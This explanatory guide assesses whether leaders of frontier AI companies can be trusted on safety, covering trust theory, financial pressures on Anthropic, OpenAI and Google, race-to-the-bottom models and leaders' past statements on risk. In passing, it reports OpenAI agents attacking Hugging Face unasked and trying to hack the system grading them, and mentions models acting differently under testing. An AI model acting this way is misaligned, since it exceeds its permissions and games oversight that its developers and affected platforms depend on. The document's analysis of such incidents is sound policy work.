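# How to judge the leaders of frontier AI companies on safety

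## What it means to trust an AI company's leaders

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Few companies fit that description in late 2026, and the leaders of several say openly that the technology could do great harm. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI all said within days of each other that AI development needs to slow down, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported. Their companies meanwhile compete for customers, capital and a technical lead. Outsiders therefore have to judge, mostly without inside information, whether these leaders would put safety first when it conflicts with those goals.

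### The companies and the people who run them

The leader is easiest to identify at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, because Amodei and Altman are their chief executives. It is less simple at Google. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, and Constantin (2026) treated him as Amodei and Altman's counterpart in *AI rivals Altman, Amodei, Hassabis head to G7 summit*. But Hassabis works under Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and a Chinese profile of the four people in charge of American AI, 钛媒体's *四位掌权者，四种命运* (2026), chose Pichai to represent Google. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is founder and chief executive, while Alexandr Wang is chief AI officer, the title that EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society’s Future* (2026) used for him in November.

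SpaceXAI's structure and leadership have both changed this year. Musk merged his AI company, xAI, into his rocket company, SpaceX, in February, according to Condon and O'Brien (2026) in *‘Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale’*. By May, every co-founder of xAI except Musk had left and a SpaceX executive, Michael Nicolls, was in charge of the AI business, according to Wayt (2026) in *SpaceX and xAI*. Musk has since said he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI, though Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) gave no date.

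The main Chinese developers include DeepSeek, which the hedge-fund manager Liang Wenfeng founded; Moonshot AI, which Yang Zhilin co-founded; and Alibaba, an online retail group that trains the Qwen models. Europe's best-known developer is Mistral, a French company that Arthur Mensch co-founded. All four have published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of major models. Anyone can download and run these models, and the companies cannot take them back.

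A company's leaders, as the term is used here, are the chief executive, founders, senior executives and directors who decide what it trains and releases. Some of their decisions are visible, such as releasing a model. Anthropic also announced in November that it had delayed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data) by at least six weeks. Amodei explained, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), that the company first wanted better security and better alignment, which is the degree to which a model does what its developers intend. Other decisions are much harder to see. Leaders choose when their own staff may start using a new model, often before any customer does, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that harm can arise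 even from a model that never reaches an outside user. Leaders also decide how heavily to guard the weights against theft, and how much computing power and how many researchers to give to safety work instead of improving the next product.

People disagree about how much these choices matter. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the danger from AI depends largely on its developers and the societies that regulate them, and rejects the idea that AI carries fixed odds of disaster. This view is convenient for someone who builds AI, but it could still be right. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, agrees that choices matter but doubts that those of one company or country can be enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer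 than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. If Lifland is right, even an admirable chief executive could not make AI safe alone, so it matters partly whether a leader would support a joint arrangement and stick to it.

Companies set out much of what they intend to do about safety in two kinds of document. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Under a typical provision, if tests show that a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, the company will hold the model back until certain safeguards are in place. A voluntary commitment is broader and can be any public promise about safety that the law doesn't require. For example, in September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting access close to an employee's,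 with offices, badges and company laptops, and Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. The company chooses the wording of both kinds of document, usually decides for itself whether it has met the terms, and can revise them later, so a reader who relies on them is largely relying on the company's leaders.

### Four questions about a leader

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a person's willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to that person, whether or not the person can monitor or control the party.

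Predictability is therefore not enough for trust. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. Everyone can predict what this boss will do, so nobody brings the news. They also separate trust from cooperation, because a person can willingly deal with someone untrustworthy if an outside control will punish cheating. In AI, inspection and law can stand in for trust in this way. But where controls are strong, Mayer and colleagues note, observers may attribute a person's good conduct to the controls. If a chief executive runs a safety test because a regulator demands it, that shows the regulator is effective but gives little reason to trust the executive.

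Mayer and colleagues trace trustworthiness to ability, benevolence and integrity. Put as questions about the leadership of a frontier developer, and with one more that their model does not list separately, these become:

1. Can they recognise a danger?
2. Do they care about the people exposed to it?
3. Do they keep their word?
4. Could they act on their intentions under pressure?

Ability is specific to a domain. Someone may be superb at raising money and hiring researchers and still misread a test result which suggests that a model behaves differently when tested than in ordinary use. No chief executive can check every such result, so in practice judging a leader's ability also means judging their advisers and whether staff report bad news to them.

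Mayer and colleagues define benevolence as a trusted person's wish to do good to the person trusting them, apart from any profit in it. Their example is a mentor who helps a junior colleague without reward. The idea applies poorly to a chief executive and several billion strangers, and Mayer and colleagues warn that their propositions, which concern one particular party trusting another within an organisation, may not carry over to other settings. It is still reasonable to ask whether a leader gives any weight to people who never bought the product and would suffer from its failure, though this is very hard to observe.

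Integrity is easier to observe. Mayer and colleagues define it as holding to principles that the person trusting finds acceptable, so keeping promises is not enough. A leader who promises to build the most powerful model as fast as possible gives no one a reason to feel safer by doing so. Their signs of integrity include consistency over time, a match between words and actions, and credible reports from other people. They also propose that integrity matters most early in a relationship, before either side has learned much about the other's goodwill. Most outsiders never get past that stage with the head of an AI company, which seems a good reason to give more weight to whether leaders keep their promises than to how sincere they sound in interviews.

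A person can have one of these qualities without another, and each is a matter of degree. A kind mentor who does not understand the company can wreck someone's career, and a chief executive who worries about safety but does not understand the safety tests could do more harm.

The pressure that leaders face is a separate question, as an invented case may show. Suppose the chief executive of a company called Halden understands the risks, loses sleep over them and has never broken a public promise. Three weeks before a launch, her testers find that the new model gives a novice useful help with one step in growing a dangerous virus. She wants two months to fix it. But Halden has committed to a data centre that it can pay for only with revenue from the new model, a rival will release something comparable on Tuesday, and two directors tell her that the board will replace her if she delays. She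 reasons that her successor would launch with no fix at all, so she stays and launches on schedule with a filter that her testers call half-finished. Halden's safety framework requires "adequate" safeguards, and by the evening before the launch she has persuaded herself that the filter is adequate.

She has told no lies. An outsider who asked only about her competence, concern and honesty would have trusted her, and the model would still have been released. The result depended mostly on things other than her character. It could have been different if the data centre bill had been smaller, if the directors had had a duty to back the delay, or if a rule had held the rival back as well.

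Mayer and colleagues say that context shapes how people perceive all three qualities. They describe a middle manager whose odd decision makes staff doubt his integrity, until they learn that he was following orders from above and forgive him. That is a fair way to judge his character, but the excuse doesn't help people who have to live with the decision, which was the same either way. One could reasonably argue that power to act already belongs under ability, since Mayer and colleagues count a mentor's influence to advance a career as an ability, and a change of policy at the top can take that influence away. It is still useful to assess power separately, because evidence that a leader understands a virus test comes from expertise and advisers, while evidence that she could stop a launch comes from contracts, shareholders, voting rights and competitors. An outsider who treats both as one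 question will probably look only at expertise and advisers.

Amodei wrote in November that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that if Anthropic ever came to believe differently, "we would stop". Lifland quotes the sentence while arguing for a pause now. Even if Amodei means it completely, we still have to ask who could prevent him from stopping, what Anthropic would lose by it, and how strong the evidence would have to be before anyone with so much at stake came to "believe differently". A leader's sincerity also doesn't remove the obstacles to any coordinated slowdown that ABC News named: competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump.

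### Who needs a judgement, and how sure they need to be

Mayer and colleagues argue that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete without "to do what?". They propose that people compare their trust with the risk they perceive, and go ahead only if the trust is greater. The same evidence about a chief executive can therefore be enough for one person and far too little for another. Brundage and colleagues conclude that outsiders such as users, policymakers, investors and insurers need to verify developers' claims but lack reliable ways to do so, partly because companies have legitimate reasons to keep many of the details confidential.

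A legislator needs the most confidence. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each published a plan for regulating AI by July 2026, and Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that they agree on independent testing and an American-led body but differ over Washington's role. A legislator has to decide how far to follow that advice and how much to leave to the companies' own promises. A law lasts for years, it will apply to chief executives whom nobody has yet appointed, and the people who would pay for a mistake had no say in the risk. So the legislator should be very sure of the leaders before letting their good intentions take the place of a check. Modest doubt is enough to justify adding one, since a needless inspection wastes time and money and a missing one could cost lives. (Checks can be badly designed or slow down useful products, which is a reason to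 choose them carefully.)

Someone considering a job at an AI company risks a few years of work and perhaps their reputation, but can resign if they misjudged its leaders. They need only moderate confidence in those leaders, provided it covers what matters to their reason for joining. For example, a safety researcher who joins to change decisions from the inside most needs to know whether the leaders have ever changed a plan because an employee objected.

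A hospital or bank that buys access to a model can manage with less trust in the company's leaders, because it can test the product on its own cases, write penalties into the contract and keep a second supplier. But it cannot easily test whether the company protects customers' data or would promptly admit to a fault, so it depends on the leaders' word for both.

Investors who are unsure about a leader can spread their money across companies and ask for a better price, so they can act on a fairly weak judgement. Their interests also differ from everyone else's, because an investor may profit, at least for a while, from a leader who gives in to pressure and launches early. A high share price is therefore not necessarily a sign that a company's leaders can be trusted on safety.

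A donor choosing between, for example, a watchdog group and a research project that depends on a company's cooperation only has to decide which grant would do more good. A judgment that is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong may be enough, and the donor can change course next year. The donor needs more confidence if the grant would give the company a good reputation it hasn't earned.

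### The order of work

It makes sense to start with the commercial and competitive pressure on a company, because nobody can judge a promise without some idea of what the company would give up by keeping it. The next step is to compare the leaders' statements about risk with their past views and their lobbying, and then their safety promises with what the company went on to do. Decisions in which the company gave up money or position deserve a separate search, since they are rarer and harder to fake. After that, the reader should find out who, if anyone, can overrule the chief executive. Current and former staff can then fill in some of what the documents leave out, and published scorecards and outside inspections can help check all of this evidence. The last step is to combine the evidence into a judgement for the particular decision at hand, such as how to vote on a bill or answer a job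 offer.

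## Estimate the commercial and competitive pressure

Most of what could stop a frontier developer's leaders from acting on a safety concern falls under six headings. An outsider can look into them one company at a time, and put a rough number on most of them:

1. Lead: how many months would the nearest rival need to match the company's best model?
2. Outside capital: how soon must the company raise money again?
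3. Committed spending: what does it owe for computing even if sales fall?
4. Revenue at stake: what would it lose by holding a model back for, say, two months?
5. Staff equity: how much of its employees' wealth depends on the share price, and when can they sell?
6. Government demands: what do officials want from the company, and what can they do to it?

The answers mean little separately, because a $50 billion computing bill is manageable for a company with $200 billion in the bank but could ruin one that has to borrow the money.

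### Anthropic after its share offering

Anthropic is the easiest company to assess, because it had to publish its finances before it listed on the stock market in November. Anthropic (2026) announced that it and some existing shareholders had sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each, for $93.5 billion. It also sold $26.0 billion of shares privately to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Anthropic itself received about $117.6 billion of the total, before fees. The company already had $131 billion on hand, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026), so it has no urgent need for outside capital.

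Anthropic's commitments are much larger than its cash. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion in future cloud computing purchases, and as much as $750 billion including chip leases. Anthropic must pay much of this even if its customers use very little. Its cash would cover about half of the smaller total or a third of the larger, and the rest has to come mainly from sales. But about 80% of its $16.28 billion revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use, and many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic told investors that to meet its commitments, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

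Commitments like these also make training look cheap, because the company has to pay for the computers even if they sit idle. In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development, four times the $2.4 billion it spent on serving customers. A company that paused training could use the computers to serve customers instead, but this would pay only while customers want more than it can already supply. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety in 2024, proposes something close to this, that the top companies should not use their computing power to improve models.

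The revenue at stake in a delay can be estimated from a company's sales. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to Mowshowitz, so two months of sales come to about $11 billion. If a two-month delay sent 10% of that to rivals, Anthropic would lose $1.1 billion; at 30%, it would lose $3.4 billion. A company with roughly $249 billion can survive either loss. The greater danger is that customers never come back, or that growth slows so much that Anthropic can't pay for its computing in later years. On these figures, its leaders could delay for two months without endangering the company, but probably not for two years.

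Staff equity also discourages delay, though it is less visible to outsiders. Existing shareholders sold only about 2% of the shares in the public offering. Employees who still hold shares would lose money if a delay lowered the price, and some might leave for a competitor. Anthropic's founders have committed to donate 80% of their wealth (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). This reduces their personal gain from a high share price, but they may still want a high price so they can give more away.

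This year the government has punished Anthropic both for restricting its models and for supplying models that officials thought dangerous. In February, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow every lawful use of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, that a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and that Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case. Separately, in June, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models, according to the newsletter essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. A leader under this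 kind of pressure can't satisfy the government just by being more careful.

### Mission and profit in the prospectus

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires its directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

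The law sets no weights for this balance. Directors could delay a profitable model and defend the decision in court, and they could probably defend launching it too. Ortutay quotes Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, who expects the real test to come when the public benefit "becomes costly". Still, the legal form matters, because directors of a public benefit corporation cannot truthfully claim that the law forces them to put profit first. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Elon Musk's bid for Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong owner, the price was so high that refusing it would have broken their duty to shareholders. The directors of Anthropic and OpenAI have more freedom because both companies are public benefit corporations.

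Anthropic spends about 30% of its IPO filing on risks, and warns investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that these harms appear only as possible costs to Anthropic. The company also lists its own candour as a risk, because opponents could quote its warnings in court. But a prospectus is meant to warn investors, and lawyers write it with lawsuits in mind, so its focus on harm to the company is weak evidence about what the leaders care about.

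The parts about strategy are more useful. Mowshowitz takes them to mean that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators (the outside inspectors that Amodei promised) on its own, but will slow the frontier only if the whole industry does. That reading was a little too strong, since Anthropic delayed its next training run weeks later without waiting for other companies. Mowshowitz also finds that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI speed up AI research, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. This is more worrying, because many safety researchers would most like to slow that kind of work.

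### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has not yet gone public and has filed its draft prospectus confidentially, so outsiders have only scattered figures. Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, expects the listing in 2027. In November 2025, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was looking at computing commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years and expected annualised revenue to pass $20 billion by the end of 2025. These figures are old for an industry in which Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold in a year, so they are not directly comparable with Anthropic's current ones. But they show that OpenAI had promised to spend far more than it earned.

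A company that is about to sell shares has more reason to avoid bad news. Mills reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to list at valuations in the trillions and faced pressure to keep improving their models to justify those valuations. Anthropic has now raised its money, but OpenAI's leaders still have to persuade investors, and delaying a model in the months before the listing could lower the price of its shares. Staff at an unlisted company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges it, so many of them also have a personal interest in a successful listing.

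Google DeepMind is in a different position because its parent, Alphabet, can pay for its research out of profit. Alphabet earned about $100 billion in net profit in 2024, according to its annual report. Its accounts don't separate out Google DeepMind, so an outsider can't calculate what a delayed Gemini model would cost. But Alphabet also earns money from search, advertising and cloud computing, and its staff hold shares in the whole company, so one late model should matter less to them than to staff at a company that sells little besides AI models.

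Hassabis is probably under less pressure from investors than Altman or Amodei, but he still faces pressure from rivals and from Pichai, who has to protect the search business against chatbots. Google would lose some customers if Anthropic got ahead, but it would also profit, because it bought Anthropic shares in the November placement and is one of the suppliers Anthropic has promised to pay for computing. All three companies face the same political demand for speed, which Trump put as "Whoever wins AI, WINS!"

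Of the three, OpenAI seems to face the most financial pressure and Google DeepMind the least. We can't yet tell from this how their leaders would behave, because a company with enough money to wait may still choose to race.

### Estimating the lead

Companies have reasons to describe their lead differently to different people, so their own estimates deserve caution. In June 2026 Anthropic said many other companies might have models in the class of its restricted Claude Mythos within 6 to 12 months, according to the blog post *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). That month the government flagged Anthropic's models as dangerous because of the security vulnerabilities they could find. Anthropic replied that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same ones, as Fortune (2026) reported. Both statements may be true, since they concern different abilities,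 but the first suggests a longer lead than the second, and each suited the argument Anthropic was making at the time.

A better method is to pick several hard tasks, find the date on which each company first released a model that could do each one, and compare the gaps. A company may be eight months ahead in finding software flaws and level with its rivals in everything else. Release dates can mislead, because a rival may have a stronger model that it hasn't released. The 6-to-12-month estimate also concerned "many" companies, so the leading rival could have been much closer than that.

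### How a lead affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of why a few months might matter so much. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and picks a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

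Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much it minds losing. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader picks safety level *s*, the rival can win only by going below *s* − *D*. It has two options:

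- It can cut its safety to just under *s* − *D* and win. Its AI then works with a probability of about *s* − *D*, so this is its expected payoff.
- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability *s*, which is worth 1 − *e* to the rival, so the expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*).

The rival holds back as long as *s* − *D* is no greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. The leader's payoff from winning is *s*, so it picks the highest *s* it can without giving the rival a reason to overtake. This is *s* = *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

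With a lead of *D* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. If the leader raised its safety level to 0.6, the rival could win with a level just under 0.4 and do better than the 0.3 payoff it would get by holding back. Halving the lead to 0.1 lowers the leader's safety level to 0.2 and raises the risk to 80%. If the lead stays at 0.2 but *e* is halved to 0.25, the risk falls to 20%.

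In this model, the leading team accepts a 60% chance of disaster even though no team prefers a disaster to any other outcome. A company leader's sincere fear of AI is therefore not much comfort, because the model already assumes such fear.

Applying the model to real companies requires converting a lead in months into *D*. One way is to divide the lead by the time a rival would save by dropping all precautions. If skipping every safety test and safeguard would save ten months, a two-month lead gives a *D* of 0.2. Nobody knows the real number of months, but the ratio shows why a short lead can be enough when safety work is quick, and a long lead can be too little when it is slow.

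More competitors raise the risk in this version of the model, because the top two teams are likely to be closer in capability. If teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and *e* is 1, the average risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Knowledge of capabilities can also raise the risk, which is only 50% when two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own.

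### Where the industry differs from the model

The percentages depend on assumptions, so they are not forecasts. One assumption is that a team with *s* = 0 is certain to cause a disaster, and several others do not hold in the real industry.

The model has one finish line, but actual companies release a new AI system every few months, and the one in second place still earns billions. This probably lowers the stakes of each round, though leaders who believe that AI will soon speed up its own development may behave as if a finish line were close. In the model only the winner can cause a disaster, but a company in third place could also release something dangerous, especially if it publishes the weights, so the industry isn't safe just because the leading company is careful.

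The model also assumes that every precaution slows a company down. Waiting for outside testers does delay a launch, but other safety work makes a product more reliable and easier to sell. The value of *e*, which measures how much a company minds losing to a rival, also differs from one pair of companies to another. Google owns shares in Anthropic, so it should mind losing to Anthropic less than losing to OpenAI. American leaders who say they must beat China presumably mind losing to a Chinese company most.

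The largest gap in Armstrong's model is that the teams choose once and can't react to each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other over time. Each can stop permanently at any moment and keep earning from what it has already built. While both are developing, a firm gains by continuing if the extra profit outweighs the added risk of ruin. Once the risk is high enough, each would rather stop if the other does.

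If each firm sees immediately when the other has stopped, the race always ends by a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and stop too. If firms find out too slowly, there are outcomes in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Both also race until disaster if each thinks it likely enough that the other is a "crazy type" that will never stop. At middling levels of trust, finding out faster can do harm, because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

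This is compatible with the finding that knowledge is dangerous, because knowing how close a rival is can make a company cut corners, while seeing that the rival has stopped can let it stop too. Someone judging a leader could therefore ask whether competitors could verify a pause. In January, at the World Economic Forum, Hassabis was asked whether he would back a pause if every competitor joined. He replied "I think so", and Amodei agreed that it would be better for the world but added that an enforceable agreement is very hard to get. As long as nobody can verify that the others have stopped, a leader can make this offer with little risk of having to act on it.

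Some experimental evidence suggests that rivalry itself changes behaviour. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more immediate reward, but added to a risk to the player, which could reach 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Early habits, the opponent's choices and fear of falling behind all helped to explain unsafe play, and attitudes to risk alone could not account for it. The players were not chief executives, and they put only themselves at risk. Much of the harm from unsafe AI development would fall on other people, which if anything makes the risk easier for a company's leaders to take.

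### Competing on safety

Amodei accepts that competition can drive a "race to the bottom" but argues that companies can also race to the top, with one company showing that a responsible practice is possible and market forces pushing the others to copy it. Amodei's main example is hiring. When candidates join Anthropic because of such a practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Amodei says that once a few candidates have done so, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect, and rivals can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

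The race model needs one change to include this claim. If recruits and customers restore half the speed a company loses through precautions, each unit of safety lowers the company's score by only half a unit, and the leader's safety level doubles to 2*D*/*e*. In the example where *D* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.5, the risk drops from 60% to 20%. So Amodei's mechanism could matter a lot if it is strong enough.

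The evidence that competition strongly pushes companies to adopt safety practices comes mostly from Amodei, who doesn't name the companies or the practices in his hiring story. The best public example may be Altman matching Amodei's September promise of embedded evaluators. But it is hard to attribute this to competition, because that same month Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at both companies, accused the frontier developers of "gambling with our lives", and both chief executives had good reason to offer the public something. A costly safety practice that rivals adopted without pressure from a scandal or a law would be more convincing evidence.

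There is also evidence against it. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and its co-founder Jared Kaplan told TIME that month that one reason was that competitors were "blazing ahead". We would expect this in a race to the bottom, and it happened at the company that argues most for the alternative. Customers may not help much either. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's weaker third quarter partly to how well its models worked compared with OpenAI's, which suggests that buyers respond quickly to quality. Kreps asks whether American companies will loosen their safeguards as they compete with open Chinese models that will probably answer anything.

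Amodei also concedes that the race to the top works best for the company in front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field. This makes the argument hard to test, because it gives sincere and ambitious leaders the same reason to stay ahead. It seems most believable for practices that cost little and are easy to see, such as publishing test results, and least believable for holding back a model while a rival sells one.

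### Agreements to slow down

If commercial pressure keeps companies from slowing down alone, the obvious remedy is to slow down together. Umoh reported in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that in September Amodei proposed limits that depended on the whole industry, and Altman suggested that the leading companies were discussing collective action. American antitrust law makes such coordination risky because it restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they sell.

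Within a week, on September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). This is an allegation, and leaders can publicly agree without having made a deal. But even a weak case can make company lawyers nervous about the meetings needed to negotiate a real agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

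The suit gives leaders a real reason to be careful about private agreements, but they can also use it as an excuse. Antitrust law doesn't stop a company from delaying its own model, and it generally doesn't stop one from asking Congress for a rule that would bind every competitor equally. So a leader who says that only a joint slowdown would work can still be expected to lobby for such a rule.

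## Compare what leaders say about risk with their past views and their lobbying

Anyone can say in an interview that AI is dangerous. Economists call a statement cheap talk when an insincere speaker can make it as easily as a sincere one, which makes it weak evidence of sincerity. A warning is better evidence if the leader gave it before they had money at stake, and so is a forecast that could embarrass them later. Lobbying is usually better evidence than either, because a company has to choose which actual rules to spend money and effort supporting or opposing.

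### Five tests for a statement about risk

1. Did the speaker hold the view before having a financial interest in it?
2. Is it specific enough to turn out wrong?
3. Does it answer the strongest objection?
4. Does the speaker say the same thing to investors, staff and legislators?
5. Does the speaker say what would change their mind?

A leader can fail some of these tests and still be sincere. Someone who began to worry only in 2023, for example, may have learned something that year. The tests also apply to leaders who play down the risk, because they too gain if legislators believe them. The main thing leaders who warn of catastrophe have to explain is why they are building the technology anyway, while for those who dismiss the danger it is why so many experts disagree.

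Most of the dated statements below come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which collected them for a panel of seven experts. The institute isn't neutral, since it organized an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). But it links to the originals, so anyone can check the quotations.

### What six leaders have said

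Amodei's early views are the best documented. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) points to a 62-page record of Amodei debating with the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in October 2013 about how to keep superintelligence from destroying humanity. Amodei did not work in technology then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed.

Amodei also makes forecasts that can be proved wrong. In July 2023 he warned Congress that AI could enable people to create biological weapons within two to three years. Nearly three years later, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that biological risks "may soon follow" cybersecurity risks, which suggests that the danger has come more slowly than he expected. He now puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 25%, but a single outcome can't show whether that percentage was right, so his forecasts with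 dates are more useful.

Amodei does less well at answering critics. He opens his essays by promising that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that he asserts this without arguing for it. In his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei said pessimists had a "hidden assumption" that a powerful AI would pursue one narrow goal at any cost. A critic in the online discussion of *On The Adolescence of Technology* replied that this is a carefully argued conclusion.

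He is better at explaining his changes of mind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He gives two reasons for wanting to slow down now. AI's growing role in building its own successors has sped up progress since about this summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. His explanation would be more convincing if he had named such triggers in advance. In June he said that stricter rules may be necessary once AI resembles "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft, but that analogy doesn't give a measurable threshold.

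Altman's early record is nearly as strong. In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, he said AI would "probably, most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world". But his advice to legislators has changed. In 2023 he urged the Senate to license AI developers and require external audits, and in 2025 he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. OpenAI also lobbied European officials in 2023 to spare models such as GPT-4 from strict obligations unless someone adapted them for particular uses. Altman could have sincerely held both of the 2023 positions, for example if he wanted licences only for much stronger models. The change between 2023 and 2025 is harder to explain, because AI had become more capable in the meantime.

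Some of Altman's forecasts are less precise than they look. In February he said that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them, but nobody knows how to measure that. Last autumn OpenAI announced a goal that was easier to check, a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. In June the company changed this to a "tandem" of people and machines, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. Outsiders could see the change because the original goal had a date.

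Hassabis signed a 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, as did Altman and Amodei, and in 2025 he compared AI to nuclear energy, which can be used for good or to destroy. By 2023 he had led DeepMind for more than a decade, so these warnings can't show what he believed before he had a stake in AI. He has been fairly consistent since then. But Pichai, Google's chief executive, told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "The biggest risk could be missing out", so a legislator who wants to know Google's view has to decide which of them to believe.

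Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, before he co-founded OpenAI or started xAI. He has since said much the same to senators, to a summit in Saudi Arabia and to the jurors in his lawsuit against Altman. But he told the senators that the chance of AI killing everyone was "above zero", a claim no event could disprove. In Saudi Arabia he was more precise, giving a 10–20% chance that AI "goes bad". In 2025 he also said that AI, not humans, would be in charge in the long term. If he believes that, it's fair to ask what he thinks safety work at xAI could achieve.

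Zuckerberg has mostly worried about who controls AI. In 2024 he said he worried more about an untrustworthy government or company having the strongest AI, and he described deception by AI systems as a longer-term theoretical risk. This view suited Meta, which was then publishing the weights of its models and could present that as a way to spread power. His claim about deception was specific enough for later events to contradict it. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents also tried to hack the system that was grading them, so AI that works against its operators is no longer theoretical. Meta has paid more attention to catastrophic risks since it changed its AI leadership in 2025.

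Arthur Mensch of Mistral plays down the risk. In 2024 he said that the discussion of existential risk was ill defined and that there was little scientific evidence for it, or for the claim that language models could help people make biological weapons. This February he called warnings about extreme risks "distraction tactics" and said that large companies use exaggerated fears to lobby for rules that would shut out smaller competitors. Mistral is one of those competitors, and Mensch's views date from after he co-founded it, so he has as much of a stake in the debate as Amodei does. He also compared the pursuit of human-level AI to "creating God", a joke about his opponents that doesn't answer their arguments. To his credit, he said in 2025 that the EU's AI Act was in a "workable state" and was not Europe's biggest problem, although a stronger complaint would have served his company better.

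### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

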